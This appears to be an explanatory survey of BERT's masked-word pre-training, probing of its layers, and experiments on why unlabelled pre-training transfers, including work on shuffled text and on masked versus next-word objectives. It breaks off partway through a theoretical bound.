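# Why pre-training without labels yields general-purpose language representations, and what probing shows about BERT's layers

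## BERT, its training and what a probe measures

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network for processing written language that researchers at Google published in 2018. For every word or word fragment in a passage, it returns a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on books and encyclopedia articles to fill in missing words and to judge whether one stretch of text followed another in the original. These texts had no labels marking the nouns or showing which person each pronoun stood for. The vectors still proved useful for tasks that have little to do with filling in blanks, and after some further training on each task, the network set new records on eleven of them.

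Researchers have since asked why the vectors BERT learns by predicting missing words transfer to other tasks, and what information about grammar, meaning and reference those vectors contain at each layer.

### Learning from unlabelled text

Language-processing programs were usually trained on labelled text. Before a program could learn to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, someone had to read and label thousands of them. Such labels cost money, and labels for grammar need trained linguists. Unlabelled text is ordinary writing with nothing added, and billions of words of it are available.

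Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, use the sentence "The early bird catches the worm" to show how a network can learn without labels. They hide "early" and "worm", and the network assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary for each gap. The right answers are in the original sentence, so a computer can mark the predictions without human help, however many sentences are collected. This is called self-supervised learning, and it is a form of pre-training when it happens before the network is adapted to a particular task.

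Linguists have long observed that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. For example, "mango" and "papaya" both appear after "a ripe" and "she peeled the", and a reader who had never seen "papaya" could work out a fair amount about it from a dozen such sentences. A network trained to predict which words fit a gap can do this more efficiently by giving similar vectors to words that fit similar gaps.

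Word vectors of this kind were widely used before BERT. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learned them from unlabelled text, but produced only one fixed vector per word, known as a static vector. The word "back" had the same vector in every sentence, whether it was an adjective, noun, verb, adverb or particle. ELMo, from early 2018, gave each occurrence of a word its own vector. It ran one network over the sentence from left to right and another from right to left, then joined their outputs, so each half of the resulting vector used context from only one side of the word. OpenAI's first GPT model, released a few months later, used the newer transformer design but drew only on the words to the left. Devlin and colleagues wanted a transformer that combined both sides in every layer, and training it to fill in blanks made this possible.

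### One sentence through the network

*Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "Janet will back the bill", which can also show how BERT processes a sentence. BERT first splits the text into word pieces from a fixed list of 30,000. Common words are single pieces, while rarer ones are split into several, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less", with a sign on the second piece to show that it continues a word. A special marker goes at the start of the sequence and another at the end.

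Each piece then gets a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the piece itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text when the input contains two. At this stage, called layer 0, the vector for "back" depends on its position and which text it is in, but not yet on the words around it.

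Attention adds information from the other pieces of the sentence to each piece's vector. An attention head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update "back", the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every piece in the sentence, including its own. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for "back" is the weighted average of all the values. For the whole sentence, the calculation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the pieces, and d is the length of a key. If "will" receives a large weight, the new vector for "back" carries information about an auxiliary verb just before it, which is good evidence that "back" is a verb here. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models* that BERT removes the block that prevents a left-to-right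 model from comparing a word with later ones. A transformer that uses context from both directions and returns one vector per piece is called an encoder.

Each layer of the smaller BERT has 12 heads with separate matrices, and the layer combines their outputs. A small feed-forward network then takes each piece's vector on its own, expands it to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function and shrinks it back to 768. Information therefore moves between words only through attention. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) also mentions the skip connection, which matters for experiments on layers. The network adds each step's input to its output and then rescales the sum. A layer therefore revises the vector it receives instead of building a new one, and information from layer 0 can persist through many layers.

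BERT stacks such layers, each with its own weights. After the first layer, the vector for "back" can reflect any other word in the sentence. After the second, it can also reflect the context that the first layer added to those words' vectors, and so on through the later layers.

During pre-training, BERT predicts hidden words from the top layer's output. Suppose the input is "Janet will ___ the bill", with a mask symbol in the gap. The true word is "back", though "pay", "sign" and "veto" would also fit. The network multiplies the final vector at that position by the table of piece vectors, which yields one score for each of the 30,000 pieces, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true word's probability, so it is about 3.0 if "back" received 0.05 and about 0.7 if it received 0.5. Training adjusts the weights in every layer, including the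 piece vectors, to lower the average loss over the hidden positions. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, the vectors at all layers therefore become useful for predicting words from their neighbours, although only the top layer makes the prediction.

### The masking recipe and the training data

Some of the input must be hidden from a network that reads in both directions, because otherwise the word to be predicted would be available to it, either directly or through the neighbouring words' vectors in the layer below. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the word pieces in each sequence at random. They replaced 80% of these with the mask symbol and 10% with a random piece from the vocabulary, and left the last 10% unchanged. The network had to predict the original piece in all three cases. If "hairy" were selected in "my dog is hairy", the input would usually end in the mask symbol, sometimes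 in a random word such as "apple", and sometimes in "hairy" itself.

BERT's training uses this mixture because the mask symbol never occurs in ordinary text, and a network that learned to make predictions only at mask symbols might keep poor vectors for everything else. With the mixture, any visible word may be wrong or may be one the network has to predict, so the network has to keep an informed vector at every position. Devlin and colleagues tested how much this matters by pre-training a version that always used the mask symbol. On a name-finding task, the change lowered the score by 0.5 points when they trained the whole network further on the task, and by 0.9 points when they used its vectors unchanged. The second drop, which is still small, is more relevant to research on what the vectors contain.

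The other objective, next-sentence prediction, used pairs of text spans. The second span followed the first in the source half the time and otherwise came from a random place in the corpus. The network used the final vector of the start marker to tell the two cases apart, with 97% to 98% accuracy. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor with the same architecture and far more training, dropped this objective, and Xiao and Zhu report no loss on later tasks at that scale. Masked-word prediction is therefore the part of BERT's training that needs explaining.

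The corpus held about 3.3 billion words: 800 million from BooksCorpus, a collection of books, and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia without its lists, tables and headers. Devlin and colleagues insisted on whole documents because shuffled single sentences contain no long stretches of connected text. Training passed over the corpus about 40 times. They released BERT in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million adjustable weights, and BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million weights. Each took four days to train, BERT-base on 16 of Google's specialised chips and BERT-large on 64. Both are tiny by later standards, since Llama 3, a text-generating model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. Their small size is part of why so many academic groups could afford to experiment on them.

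### Frozen and fine-tuned use

There are two ways to use a pre-trained encoder for a downstream task, meaning a task with its own labelled data. Both replace the part that predicted missing words with a new output component. Fine-tuning then trains all the weights in the encoder and the new component on the labelled data, while frozen use keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains only the new component.

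Devlin and colleagues compared fine-tuning with using BERT's frozen vectors on the same task, marking the people, places and organisations in news text. Scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names found. Fine-tuned BERT-base scored 96.4. With the encoder frozen, the concatenated vectors of the last four layers scored 96.1, the second-to-last layer alone 95.6, the last layer 94.9, and layer 0 91.0. So the vectors contained nearly everything the task needed before any labelled examples were used, and the last layer was not the best single source of it. The comparison is only a rough measure of what each layer contains, because the component on top was a two-layer network that processed the whole sentence and could extract a good deal from context even when it started from layer 0.

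### How a probe works

A probe is a sharper tool for the same purpose. It is a small classifier that receives the frozen vectors of a model and predicts a property that linguists have labelled by hand. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates the first experiments of this type to 2015, when the vectors in question were static ones. Four properties come up again and again in the work on BERT:

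- A word's part of speech is its grammatical class, such as noun, verb or adjective.
- A dependency tree links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. In "Janet will back the bill", "the" depends on "bill", and "Janet", "will" and "bill" all depend on "back", which is the root of the tree.
- A semantic role is the part a phrase plays in an event. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the pusher and John the one who gets pushed. Roles can cut across grammar: the door is the thing that opens both in "Mary opened the door", where it is the object, and in "The door opened", where it is the subject.
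- Coreference holds between expressions that refer to the same thing, as "Obama" and "the former president" may do in a news story.

The simplest example is a probe for part of speech. Researchers start with sentences in which linguists have tagged every word, such as "back" as a verb in "Janet will back the bill" and as a noun in "a small building in the back". They run the sentences through BERT-base with its weights frozen and save each word's vector at, say, layer 4. If a word is split into several pieces, one option is to keep the vector of the first. They then train a linear classifier on these vectors. Bau Lab's tutorial *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability* writes the classifier as ŷ = Wh + b, where h is the word's vector, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. With the 17 word classes of the Universal Dependencies scheme, W has 17 rows of 768 numbers, and the classifier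 picks the class with the highest score. Its only input is h, so any information it uses about the word's context must be in h.

The researcher then scores the classifier on tagged sentences that were not used to train it, and repeats the whole procedure for each remaining layer from 0 to 12. The thirteen resulting accuracies show which layer's vectors best allow a linear classifier to predict part of speech. They do not show that BERT uses this information, a limitation that Belinkov puts at the centre of his review.

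### What to compare a score with

A probe's accuracy can't be judged as high or low on its own, a problem Belinkov illustrates with a score of 87.8%. For English parts of speech, that score would be poor. Jurafsky and Martin report that a program that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag from the training data is right about 92% of the time on newspaper text. Human annotators are right about 97% of the time. The program does well because, although more than half of the words in running text can take more than one tag, most of those words usually take the same one.

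A probe on layer 0 measures how well word identity alone predicts a label. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) compared layer 0 of BERT-base with a learned mixture of all the layers, using a probe slightly more powerful than a linear one. On part of speech, layer 0 scored 88.4 F1 and the mixture scored 96.7. The 8.3-point gain comes from context and removes about 70% of the errors.

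The other baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture as the real one but random weights. It is needed because even a random network mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, and a classifier may be able to exploit that. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured this effect in LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word. Their untrained network came within about 3 percentage points of their best trained one on part of speech. It was 8 points behind on supertags, a much finer set of over a thousand grammatical categories.

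Those results came from probes trained on the full set of about 50,000 sentences. When Zhang and Bowman cut the set to 1%, the untrained network fell below every trained one, and below the baseline of always choosing each word's most frequent tag. They suspected that the random vectors preserved the identity of neighbouring words, and that a probe with enough examples could memorise which word combinations went with which tags. A further test supported this explanation, as probes recovered nearby words more accurately from the untrained network's vectors than from any trained network's. Training had apparently replaced some of that detail with something closer to grammatical categories.

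Tenney and colleagues ran a similar check on ELMo, keeping its layer 0 and replacing all the weights above it with random ones. This randomized version still clearly outperformed layer 0 alone. Across their tasks, the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's improvement over layer 0, and the architecture alone accounted for the rest.

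## What training without labels adds, and what the text must contain

BERT became known largely through its results on GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine English tasks with one overall score. In the best known task, MNLI, a model classifies the first of two sentences as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither. Other tasks involve predicting whether a film review is favourable (SST-2), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), or whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on each task, and it scored 80.5 on the official leaderboard, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT.

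BERT's lead over GPT tended to be widest where labels were scarce. On RTE, a task much like MNLI but with only 2,500 labelled examples, BERT-large scored 70.1 against GPT's 56.0. On MNLI, with 392,000 examples, it scored 86.7 against 82.1. BERT-large has about three times as many weights as GPT, but size does not explain the whole lead, because BERT-base is the same size as GPT and still averaged 79.6 against 75.1 over eight of the tasks. GPT was also pre-trained, so these scores compare two ways of pre-training. Later experiments showed that the gain over no pre-training at all is much larger.

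Devlin and colleagues also pre-trained versions of BERT-base on the same text but without parts of the original training method. They tested each version on four GLUE tasks and on SQuAD, where a model marks the words in a passage that answer a question.

| Version of BERT-base | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Without next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
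| Left-to-right prediction only | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Left-to-right, with an extra two-directional layer | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

Removing next-sentence prediction lowered BERT's score by 3.5 points on QNLI and by little on other tasks. Replacing masked-word prediction with left-to-right prediction as well lowered scores by a further 9 points on MRPC and 10 on SQuAD. The left-to-right model could not use later words in either pre-training or fine-tuning, so this comparison does not separate the effects of the two. When Devlin and colleagues added a new layer that read in both directions, the model regained about 7 of the 10 points on SQuAD. Much of the SQuAD loss therefore came from missing later context when the model was applied to the task, and less from what it had learned in pre-training.

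A version of BERT with 3 layers had a perplexity of 5.84 on hidden words, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely words, and it scored 77.9 on MNLI. With 24 layers and wider vectors, perplexity fell to 3.23 and the MNLI score rose to 86.6. The score on MRPC, which has only 3,600 training examples, rose from 79.8 to 87.8. Better prediction of hidden words went along with better transfer, although a larger network might have done better at both for separate reasons.

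There are three main explanations of why pre-training helps. A very large corpus may give the network knowledge of grammar and the world that a few thousand labelled examples could not supply. The network may mostly learn which words tend to appear together (co-occurrence statistics). Or pre-training may simply give fine-tuning better starting weights, so that it finds a good solution more easily. All three can be true at once, but they imply different results when researchers change the text. If the large corpus is what matters, a small one should lose most of the gain. If co-occurrence is enough, shuffling the words within each sentence should do little harm. If the starting weights matter most, pre-training should help even when it brings in no new text.

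### Labels against no labels on the same text

In the name-finding test of BERT's frozen vectors, the network on top had access to the whole sentence. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used a linear probe that took only the vector of one word or the vectors of a pair of words. Their seventeen tasks ranged from identifying parts of speech to judging whether an event took place. For example, "Jo didn't remember leaving" implies that Jo left, while "Jo didn't remember to leave" implies that Jo did not.

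On the ten tasks with earlier published results, linear probes on BERT-large averaged 85.1, using the best layer for each task. The same probes on GloVe's static vectors averaged 59.9, and the best earlier systems without pre-training, many of them built for a single task, averaged 83.4. BERT did particularly well on the roles that prepositions express (79.2 against 66.9 for the earlier systems) and on spotting grammatical errors (46.5 against 39.8). It did worse than the earlier systems on names (84.4 against 91.4).

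A low score can mean that the information is missing from the vector, or that a linear probe is too weak to extract it. Liu and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by using stronger probes on ELMo. For recognizing names, a probe with one hidden layer raised the score from 82.9 to 87.2, so the vectors held information that the linear probe had missed. For finding the phrases that a word like "and" joins, the hidden-layer probe reached only 55.1, while a probe that could read the rest of the sentence reached 87.1, so ELMo's vectors evidently lacked much of what this task needs.

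The layers also differed in how well they transferred. In BERT and the other transformers, the best layer varied with the task and was usually near the middle. In these models, a learned mixture of layers beat any single layer on most tasks. In the LSTM versions of ELMo, the first layer above the word vectors was consistently the best. Liu and colleagues suspected that layers close to the output specialise in predicting words, at the expense of more general information. They tested this by training a new word predictor on each layer of ELMo, because the code for pre-training BERT was not yet public. Layers that were better for predicting words generally did worse on the probing tasks.

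In their most direct test of training without labels, Liu and colleagues kept the network and the text fixed and varied the training task. They trained copies of ELMo on the Penn Treebank, about 40,000 newspaper sentences that linguists have parsed by hand. One copy learned to predict neighbouring words, and eleven others learned to predict different kinds of label, such as parts of speech or types of grammatical dependency. They then probed the frozen vectors on nine other tasks. With a learned mixture of layers, word prediction averaged 66.5, the two best kinds of label 66.1, and an untrained network 54.4. But for an individual task, training on closely related labels often worked better than word prediction.

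With the same amount of text, word prediction beat training on the best labels by less than half a point. Its larger advantage is that it can use far more text. When ELMo was trained to predict words in 800 million words of news, its best layer averaged 79.1. The larger corpus also changed which layers held the useful information. After training on the treebank, no higher layer did better than layer 0. After training on the large corpus, the first contextual layer scored almost 15 points higher than layer 0. These results support the large-corpus explanation, at least for frozen vectors. The evidence is different for fine-tuning, which can make up for much of what pre-training did not teach.

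### Pre-training on the task's own text

In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) pre-trained a network from random weights on the sentences of a downstream dataset, without the labels, instead of on a large corpus. Then they fine-tuned it on the same sentences with the labels. They mainly used a small version of ELECTRA, which learns to detect words that a second network has filled in, and repeated the tests with RoBERTa.

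Pre-training on a task's own text can recover much of the gain from standard pre-training. On MNLI, ELECTRA scored 65.5 with no pre-training, 78.4 after pre-training on MNLI's own sentences, and 82.3 after standard pre-training on books and Wikipedia. MNLI's sentences alone gave 12.9 of the 16.8 points gained, or 77%. Across ten classification datasets, the task's own text recovered an average of 104% of the gain, and on seven of them it did better than the standard corpus, which was at least ten times larger. The percentages exaggerate some differences. The highest, 131% on a news-topic dataset, comes from scores of 91.8 with no pre-training, 94.3 with the dataset's own text and 93.7 with the standard corpus.

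Pre-training on the task's own text recovered less of the large corpus's gain on harder tasks. On question answering, name finding and choosing a plausible continuation of a story, ELECTRA recovered 71% to 78% of the gain and RoBERTa 40% to 78%. RoBERTa's lowest figure was for name finding, where it scored 63.7 without pre-training, 72.6 with the task's text and 86.3 with the large corpus. This would be expected if the large corpus supplies knowledge, since a few megabytes of text mention few people and places.

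Pre-training on one dataset's text also improved results on other datasets. Pre-training on 27 megabytes of news raised ELECTRA's GLUE score from 53.2 to 74.3, compared with 79.4 for the standard model. With text from Yahoo's question-and-answer site, the score was 79.5, but with 1.4 gigabytes of Amazon reviews, the largest dataset, it was only 66.1. The kind of text evidently matters as well as the amount.

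Having related sentences next to each other helped. Devlin and colleagues insisted on whole documents for BERT, but pre-training on MNLI's text, a list of unrelated pairs of related sentences, gave about 96% of the standard gain on GLUE. When Krishna and colleagues shuffled the order of the sentences in such datasets, the GLUE score dropped sharply. Continuous prose may be unnecessary as long as neighbouring sentences are related.

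The clearest evidence for the starting-point explanation comes from PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Without pre-training, ELECTRA scored 50.0, no better than chance. After pre-training on the same sentences, it scored 97.5, slightly above the standard model's 97.3. This pre-training used no outside text, so the network must have benefited from the masked-word objective itself. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the objective may teach general properties of language better than the labels do, or that it may only adjust the weights so that fine-tuning runs smoothly.

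Networks with similar scores had not necessarily learned the same things. On 14.8% of the MNLI test examples, either the network pre-trained on the task's text or the standard one was right, but not both. For two fine-tuned copies of the same pre-trained network, the figure was 6% to 7%. Krishna and colleagues also point out that their networks and corpora were small by current standards, and that very large models can do tasks without fine-tuning, which requires knowledge from pre-training.

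### Shuffled words

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words within each sentence of the large corpus of books and Wikipedia text used to pre-train BERT, so that no word stayed in its place. "Janet will back the bill" might become "bill the Janet back will". They pre-trained RoBERTa on the shuffled text, then fine-tuned and tested it on sentences in their normal order.

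The experiment had three baselines. One network was trained on words drawn at random according to their overall frequency, which removes co-occurrence patterns as well as word order. Another was trained on the natural text but had no position vectors, so it could not distinguish different word orders. The last had no pre-training.

| Pre-training of RoBERTa | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
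| Natural sentences | 86.1 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 82.6 | 89.1 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 71.9 | 66.9 | 83.2 | 58.6 |
| Natural sentences, no position vectors | 63.4 | 77.6 | 83.2 | 57.2 |
| None | 65.7 | 62.2 | 82.0 | 56.6 |

Shuffling lowered the average score across PAWS and the GLUE tasks scored by accuracy by only 3.3 points. By the measure that Krishna and colleagues used, the network trained on shuffled text kept 83% to 89% of the gain on MNLI, QNLI and PAWS. Shuffling chunks of up to four words, which leaves some phrases intact, lowered the average by 1.3 points. Sinha and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of masked-word prediction comes from co-occurrence and little from learned grammar.

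The frequency baseline is also evidence against a simple form of the starting-point explanation. That network had the same architecture, amount of text and number of training steps. If any long run of masked-word prediction produced good starting weights, it should have done well. On QNLI, it gained less than 5 points over no pre-training, while the network trained on shuffled text gained nearly 27, so the text has to contain words that naturally occur together.

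RoBERTa without pre-training scored 65.7 on MNLI here, but only 31.8 in Krishna and colleagues' experiments. Their score is about what one gets by guessing among three labels, so their model had probably failed to train. With 65.7 as the baseline, the share of the gain that their pre-trained RoBERTa recovered on MNLI would fall from 88% to roughly 62%. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their models differently, but it shows how much such percentages depend on a fair score without pre-training.

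A network pre-trained on shuffled sentences does so well partly because it learns about word order during fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues checked this by shuffling the fine-tuning sentences as well, while still testing on ordinary ones. Accuracy barely changed on QNLI and on a set of paired questions from Quora, so those tasks need little word order. It fell clearly on the others, most of all on PAWS, RTE and a task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical.

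Tests without fine-tuning showed a much larger drop in performance. Sinha and colleagues used minimal pairs, which are a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one respect. For example, given "The letters from the bank ___ late", a model has to give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, the network trained on natural text was right 91% of the time and the one trained on shuffled text 59%, where guessing gives 50%. On a second set, the scores were 88% and 71%. A third set showed no real difference, but its results varied widely between training runs.

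The probe results were harder to interpret. With a non-linear probe for dependency trees, the natural network scored 80.4 on web text, the shuffled one 69.3 and the frequency network 74.2. The frequency network was trained only on random words and can't have learned English grammar, so the probe must have learned much of the task from its own training data.

### How word order survives shuffling

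The performance of the network without position vectors is hard to explain by co-occurrence. It was trained on natural sentences, with every co-occurrence intact, but did far worse than the shuffled network. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that adding position vectors at fine-tuning improved only its MNLI score, which random noise also raised slightly. A network apparently has to learn to use positions during pre-training, so something in the shuffled text must have made them useful. The researchers identified three sources of information about order.

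The most important clue to word order remains because Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces. If "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less", the two pieces stay adjacent and in order wherever the word lands. A network can predict a hidden piece better by looking at the adjacent positions, so it learns that nearby positions matter.

Shuffling also leaves some neighbouring words together by chance, especially in short sentences. There are only two ways to move every word in "Janet paid promptly": "paid promptly Janet" and "promptly Janet paid". Each keeps one of the original neighbouring pairs. Longer sentences keep a smaller share of their pairs, but the original pairs still appear often across a whole corpus.

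The last source is sentence length. Some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones, so a word gives some evidence of where its sentence is likely to end. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this with small networks. When they shuffled words across the entire corpus, the position vectors showed no pattern. But a pattern appeared when they drew the words for short and long sentences from two different frequency lists, even though the words within each sentence were in random order.

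They also trained a linear classifier on the full-sized networks' vectors to predict which of two words came first in a natural sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for the natural network, 72% for the shuffled one and 50% for the one without position vectors. However, the shuffled network receives each word's position as input, so its vectors could preserve that information without the network having learned anything about English word order. The analysis of the position vectors is more convincing evidence, because it traces the information back to the training text.

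The shuffled network learned mostly about local word order. When a probe for dependency trees was applied to both networks, the shuffled network's score was closest to the natural network's for adjacent words and fell further behind for more distant ones. Ravishankar and colleagues then tested tasks that depend more on who did what. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader needs word order to know that Sid did the explaining, and so that "he" is Sid. On WinoGrande, a large set of such puzzles with two possible answers, shuffled pre-training lowered accuracy from 62.9 to 55.7. On ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, the score fell from 73.5 to 61.1. By their calculation, the average loss was 8.1 points on the tasks that needed the most context, compared with 3.3 on GLUE.

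GLUE may be a poor test of the effects of word order because order adds little information there. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to rearrange shuffled sentences into their most likely order. Shuffling the input lowered scores on nearly all the tasks, but little or none of the loss remained after the rearranging. The words alone are usually enough to infer how they fit together. Sinha and colleagues had anticipated this point and replied that grammar concerns a sentence's actual order, which is not always the most likely one. Their networks pre-trained on shuffled text also scored low on minimal pairs, which suggests that these networks had not learned to recover the original order. Factual knowledge seems to depend even less on order. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested the same networks on word analogies and found that scores differed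 only slightly between natural and shuffled pre-training, but were much lower without position vectors.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Most of the gain on GLUE comes from learning which words occur together in a sentence, provided the network also learns to use positions. But subject-verb agreement and tasks that depend on who did what to whom require pre-training on sentences with their words in natural order.

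### Masked words against next words

Most large models since BERT have learned by predicting the next word, so it matters whether an encoder needs to train on masked words. Devlin and colleagues' comparison could not settle this, because their left-to-right network still read only left to right during fine-tuning. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) let every network read in both directions during fine-tuning, however it had been pre-trained. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion weights, all on the same web text in the same order, and ran over 15,000 fine-tuning tests.

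In models with 610 million weights, masked-word training with 40% of the word pieces hidden averaged 87.0 on sentence classification, compared with 83.6 for next-word training. The scores were 79.6 and 76.2 on document retrieval, and 62.8 and 42.1 on question answering. Next-word training scored slightly higher only on recognizing names, at 92.7 to 92.2. The question-answering gap is partly due to one dataset, ReCoRD, on which the next-word model scored almost zero. On SQuAD the scores were 77.8 and 69.4. Fine-tuning lasted at most 1,000 steps, which may also have been too few for a next-word model to learn to use the words to the right.

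Next-word training led on sentence classification after 5,000 steps, by 78.6 to 72.5, but masked-word training was ahead by 86.4 to 83.5 at 40,000 steps. Next-word training probably learned faster at first because it scores a prediction at every position, while masked-word training scores one only where a word is hidden. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues therefore combined them. Spending the first quarter of training on next words and the rest on masked words reliably beat masked words alone for the same amount of computation. Models with next-word training were also less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning, as one would expect from a better starting point.

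In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) dispute the benefit of switching. They trained pairs of models with the same architecture and data, one to predict masked words and the other to predict the next word. They used up to 2 trillion word pieces, about twenty times as much text as the other study. On MNLI, a masked-word model with 150 million weights scored 89.2, while a next-word model with 400 million scored 88.2. Training the finished next-word models with masking for a further 50 billion pieces did not close the gap on MNLI. It nearly did on retrieval, where the 400-million-weight model trained this way scored 41.4 and the masked-word model of the same size scored 42.2. Weller and colleagues suggest that next-word training looked good in the other study because models trained that way learn faster from limited text.

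However, the two studies tested rather different switches. Weller and colleagues changed the objective after training had finished and trained on only about 2.5% more text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave masked-word prediction a third of the total training in their longest test of this kind, and a larger share when they planned the switch from the start. Changing the objective may work when done early but fail when done late and briefly.

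Both studies agree that masked-word training alone gives better encoders than next-word training alone on most classification and retrieval tasks. *NeoMME* (2026) likewise describes the choice as task-dependent, and lists recent encoders converted from next-word models, such as LFM2.5-Encoder and BidirLM. Training recipes have also improved a good deal since 2018. In Weller and colleagues' tests, BERT-base averaged 84.7 on GLUE, while their own encoder of similar size averaged 88.9.

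In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) adapted ModernBERT, an updated encoder from 2024, and its French counterpart to medical text. One version of each model predicted masked words throughout. The other switched to predicting the next word, then returned to masked words for a short final phase. Both versions used the same data and computation. On eight French tasks, the detour raised the smaller model's average score from 58.9 to 61.6 and the larger model's from 63.0 to 64.2. The gains in English were 0.3 to 0.8 points. The researchers also looked inside the network for the source of the benefit.

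They compared the two versions layer by layer and found that the next-word phase had changed the lower layers most, and that returning to masked words did not undo this. They then repeated the French experiment with some layers frozen during the next-word phase. Freezing the first eight of the 22 layers removed the whole benefit, while freezing the next seven left it intact. The finished model never predicts next words, so the benefit came from how that phase changed the lower layers.

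This is good evidence that the starting point matters, but part of that starting point seems to be knowledge from the text. Touchent and de la Clergerie think the English gains were smaller because ModernBERT had probably already been trained on medical writing, while the French model had not and so had more to learn in its lower layers.

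## Why predicting missing words produces reusable features

Networks pre-trained on shuffled text keep most of the gain on GLUE, so much of that gain evidently comes from knowing which words occur together. It is still not obvious why a network that is good at guessing "back" in "Janet will ___ the bill" should produce vectors from which a simple classifier can tell whether a film review is favourable. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) gave a mathematical argument for why it should in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*. They studied models that predict the next word and left BERT to future work, but the first steps of their argument apply equally well to predicting a hidden word in the middle of a sentence.

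### From word probabilities to labels

Suppose only two words can follow a certain text, "good" 80% of the time and "bad" 20%. A model that predicts these probabilities has an average loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. An overconfident model that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.54, and one that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.59. In general, the average loss is a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is zero only when the two are identical, so the true distribution over words gives the lowest possible loss, and training moves the model towards it. The gap between a model's loss and this minimum is called ε.

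Classification can be turned into sentence completion. After a favourable review, ":)" is more likely than ":(", so comparing the two probabilities gives a guess at the label. In practice, the most likely word after a finished review is one like "The", which starts another sentence. Saunshi and colleagues therefore add a prompt such as "This movie is", after which adjectives like "good" and "boring" become likely. They use "This article is about" to sort news stories by topic. The same approach applies to grammar. Nearly all the words that fit the gap in "Janet will ___ the bill" are verbs, so the total probability of the verbs indicates what part of speech belongs there.

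A linear classifier that takes the word probabilities as input can make such comparisons. With a weight of +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for every other word, a positive total indicates a favourable review. Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if such a classifier can solve it from the true word probabilities. Formally, a task is (τ, B)-natural if some set of weights between −B and B gives an average classification loss of at most τ. A small τ means that the likely completions distinguish the labels well. If B is also small, the words that distinguish the labels are probable enough that the classifier does not have to magnify tiny differences.

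Some tasks are not natural. For example, whether a review has an even number of words has practically no effect on what comes next, so no choice of weights would help the classifier detect it. A less artificial example is working out whom a pronoun refers to. "He" may refer to Sid in one sentence and Mark in another, but the classifier has to use the same weights for every sentence. A prompt that turned the problem into a yes-or-no question might get around this, but the result would then depend on the prompt.

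### How the loss limits the error

Here are two film reviews with invented probabilities for the word after "This movie is". The rest of the probability goes to other words. The score uses weights of +1 and −1.

| Review | "good" | "bad" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I laughed the whole way home." | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
| "We left after twenty minutes." | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.20 |

Both scores have the right sign, but the theorem concerns a classification loss that also depends on their size. It allows, for example, the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the size of a correct score, with a minimum of zero. The two reviews have losses of 0.75 and 0.80, so τ is their average, 0.775. If the weights are +5 and −5 instead, the scores become +1.25 and −1.00, and τ falls to zero.

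Saunshi and colleagues proved that a classifier on the model's own probabilities can achieve a loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε/γ),

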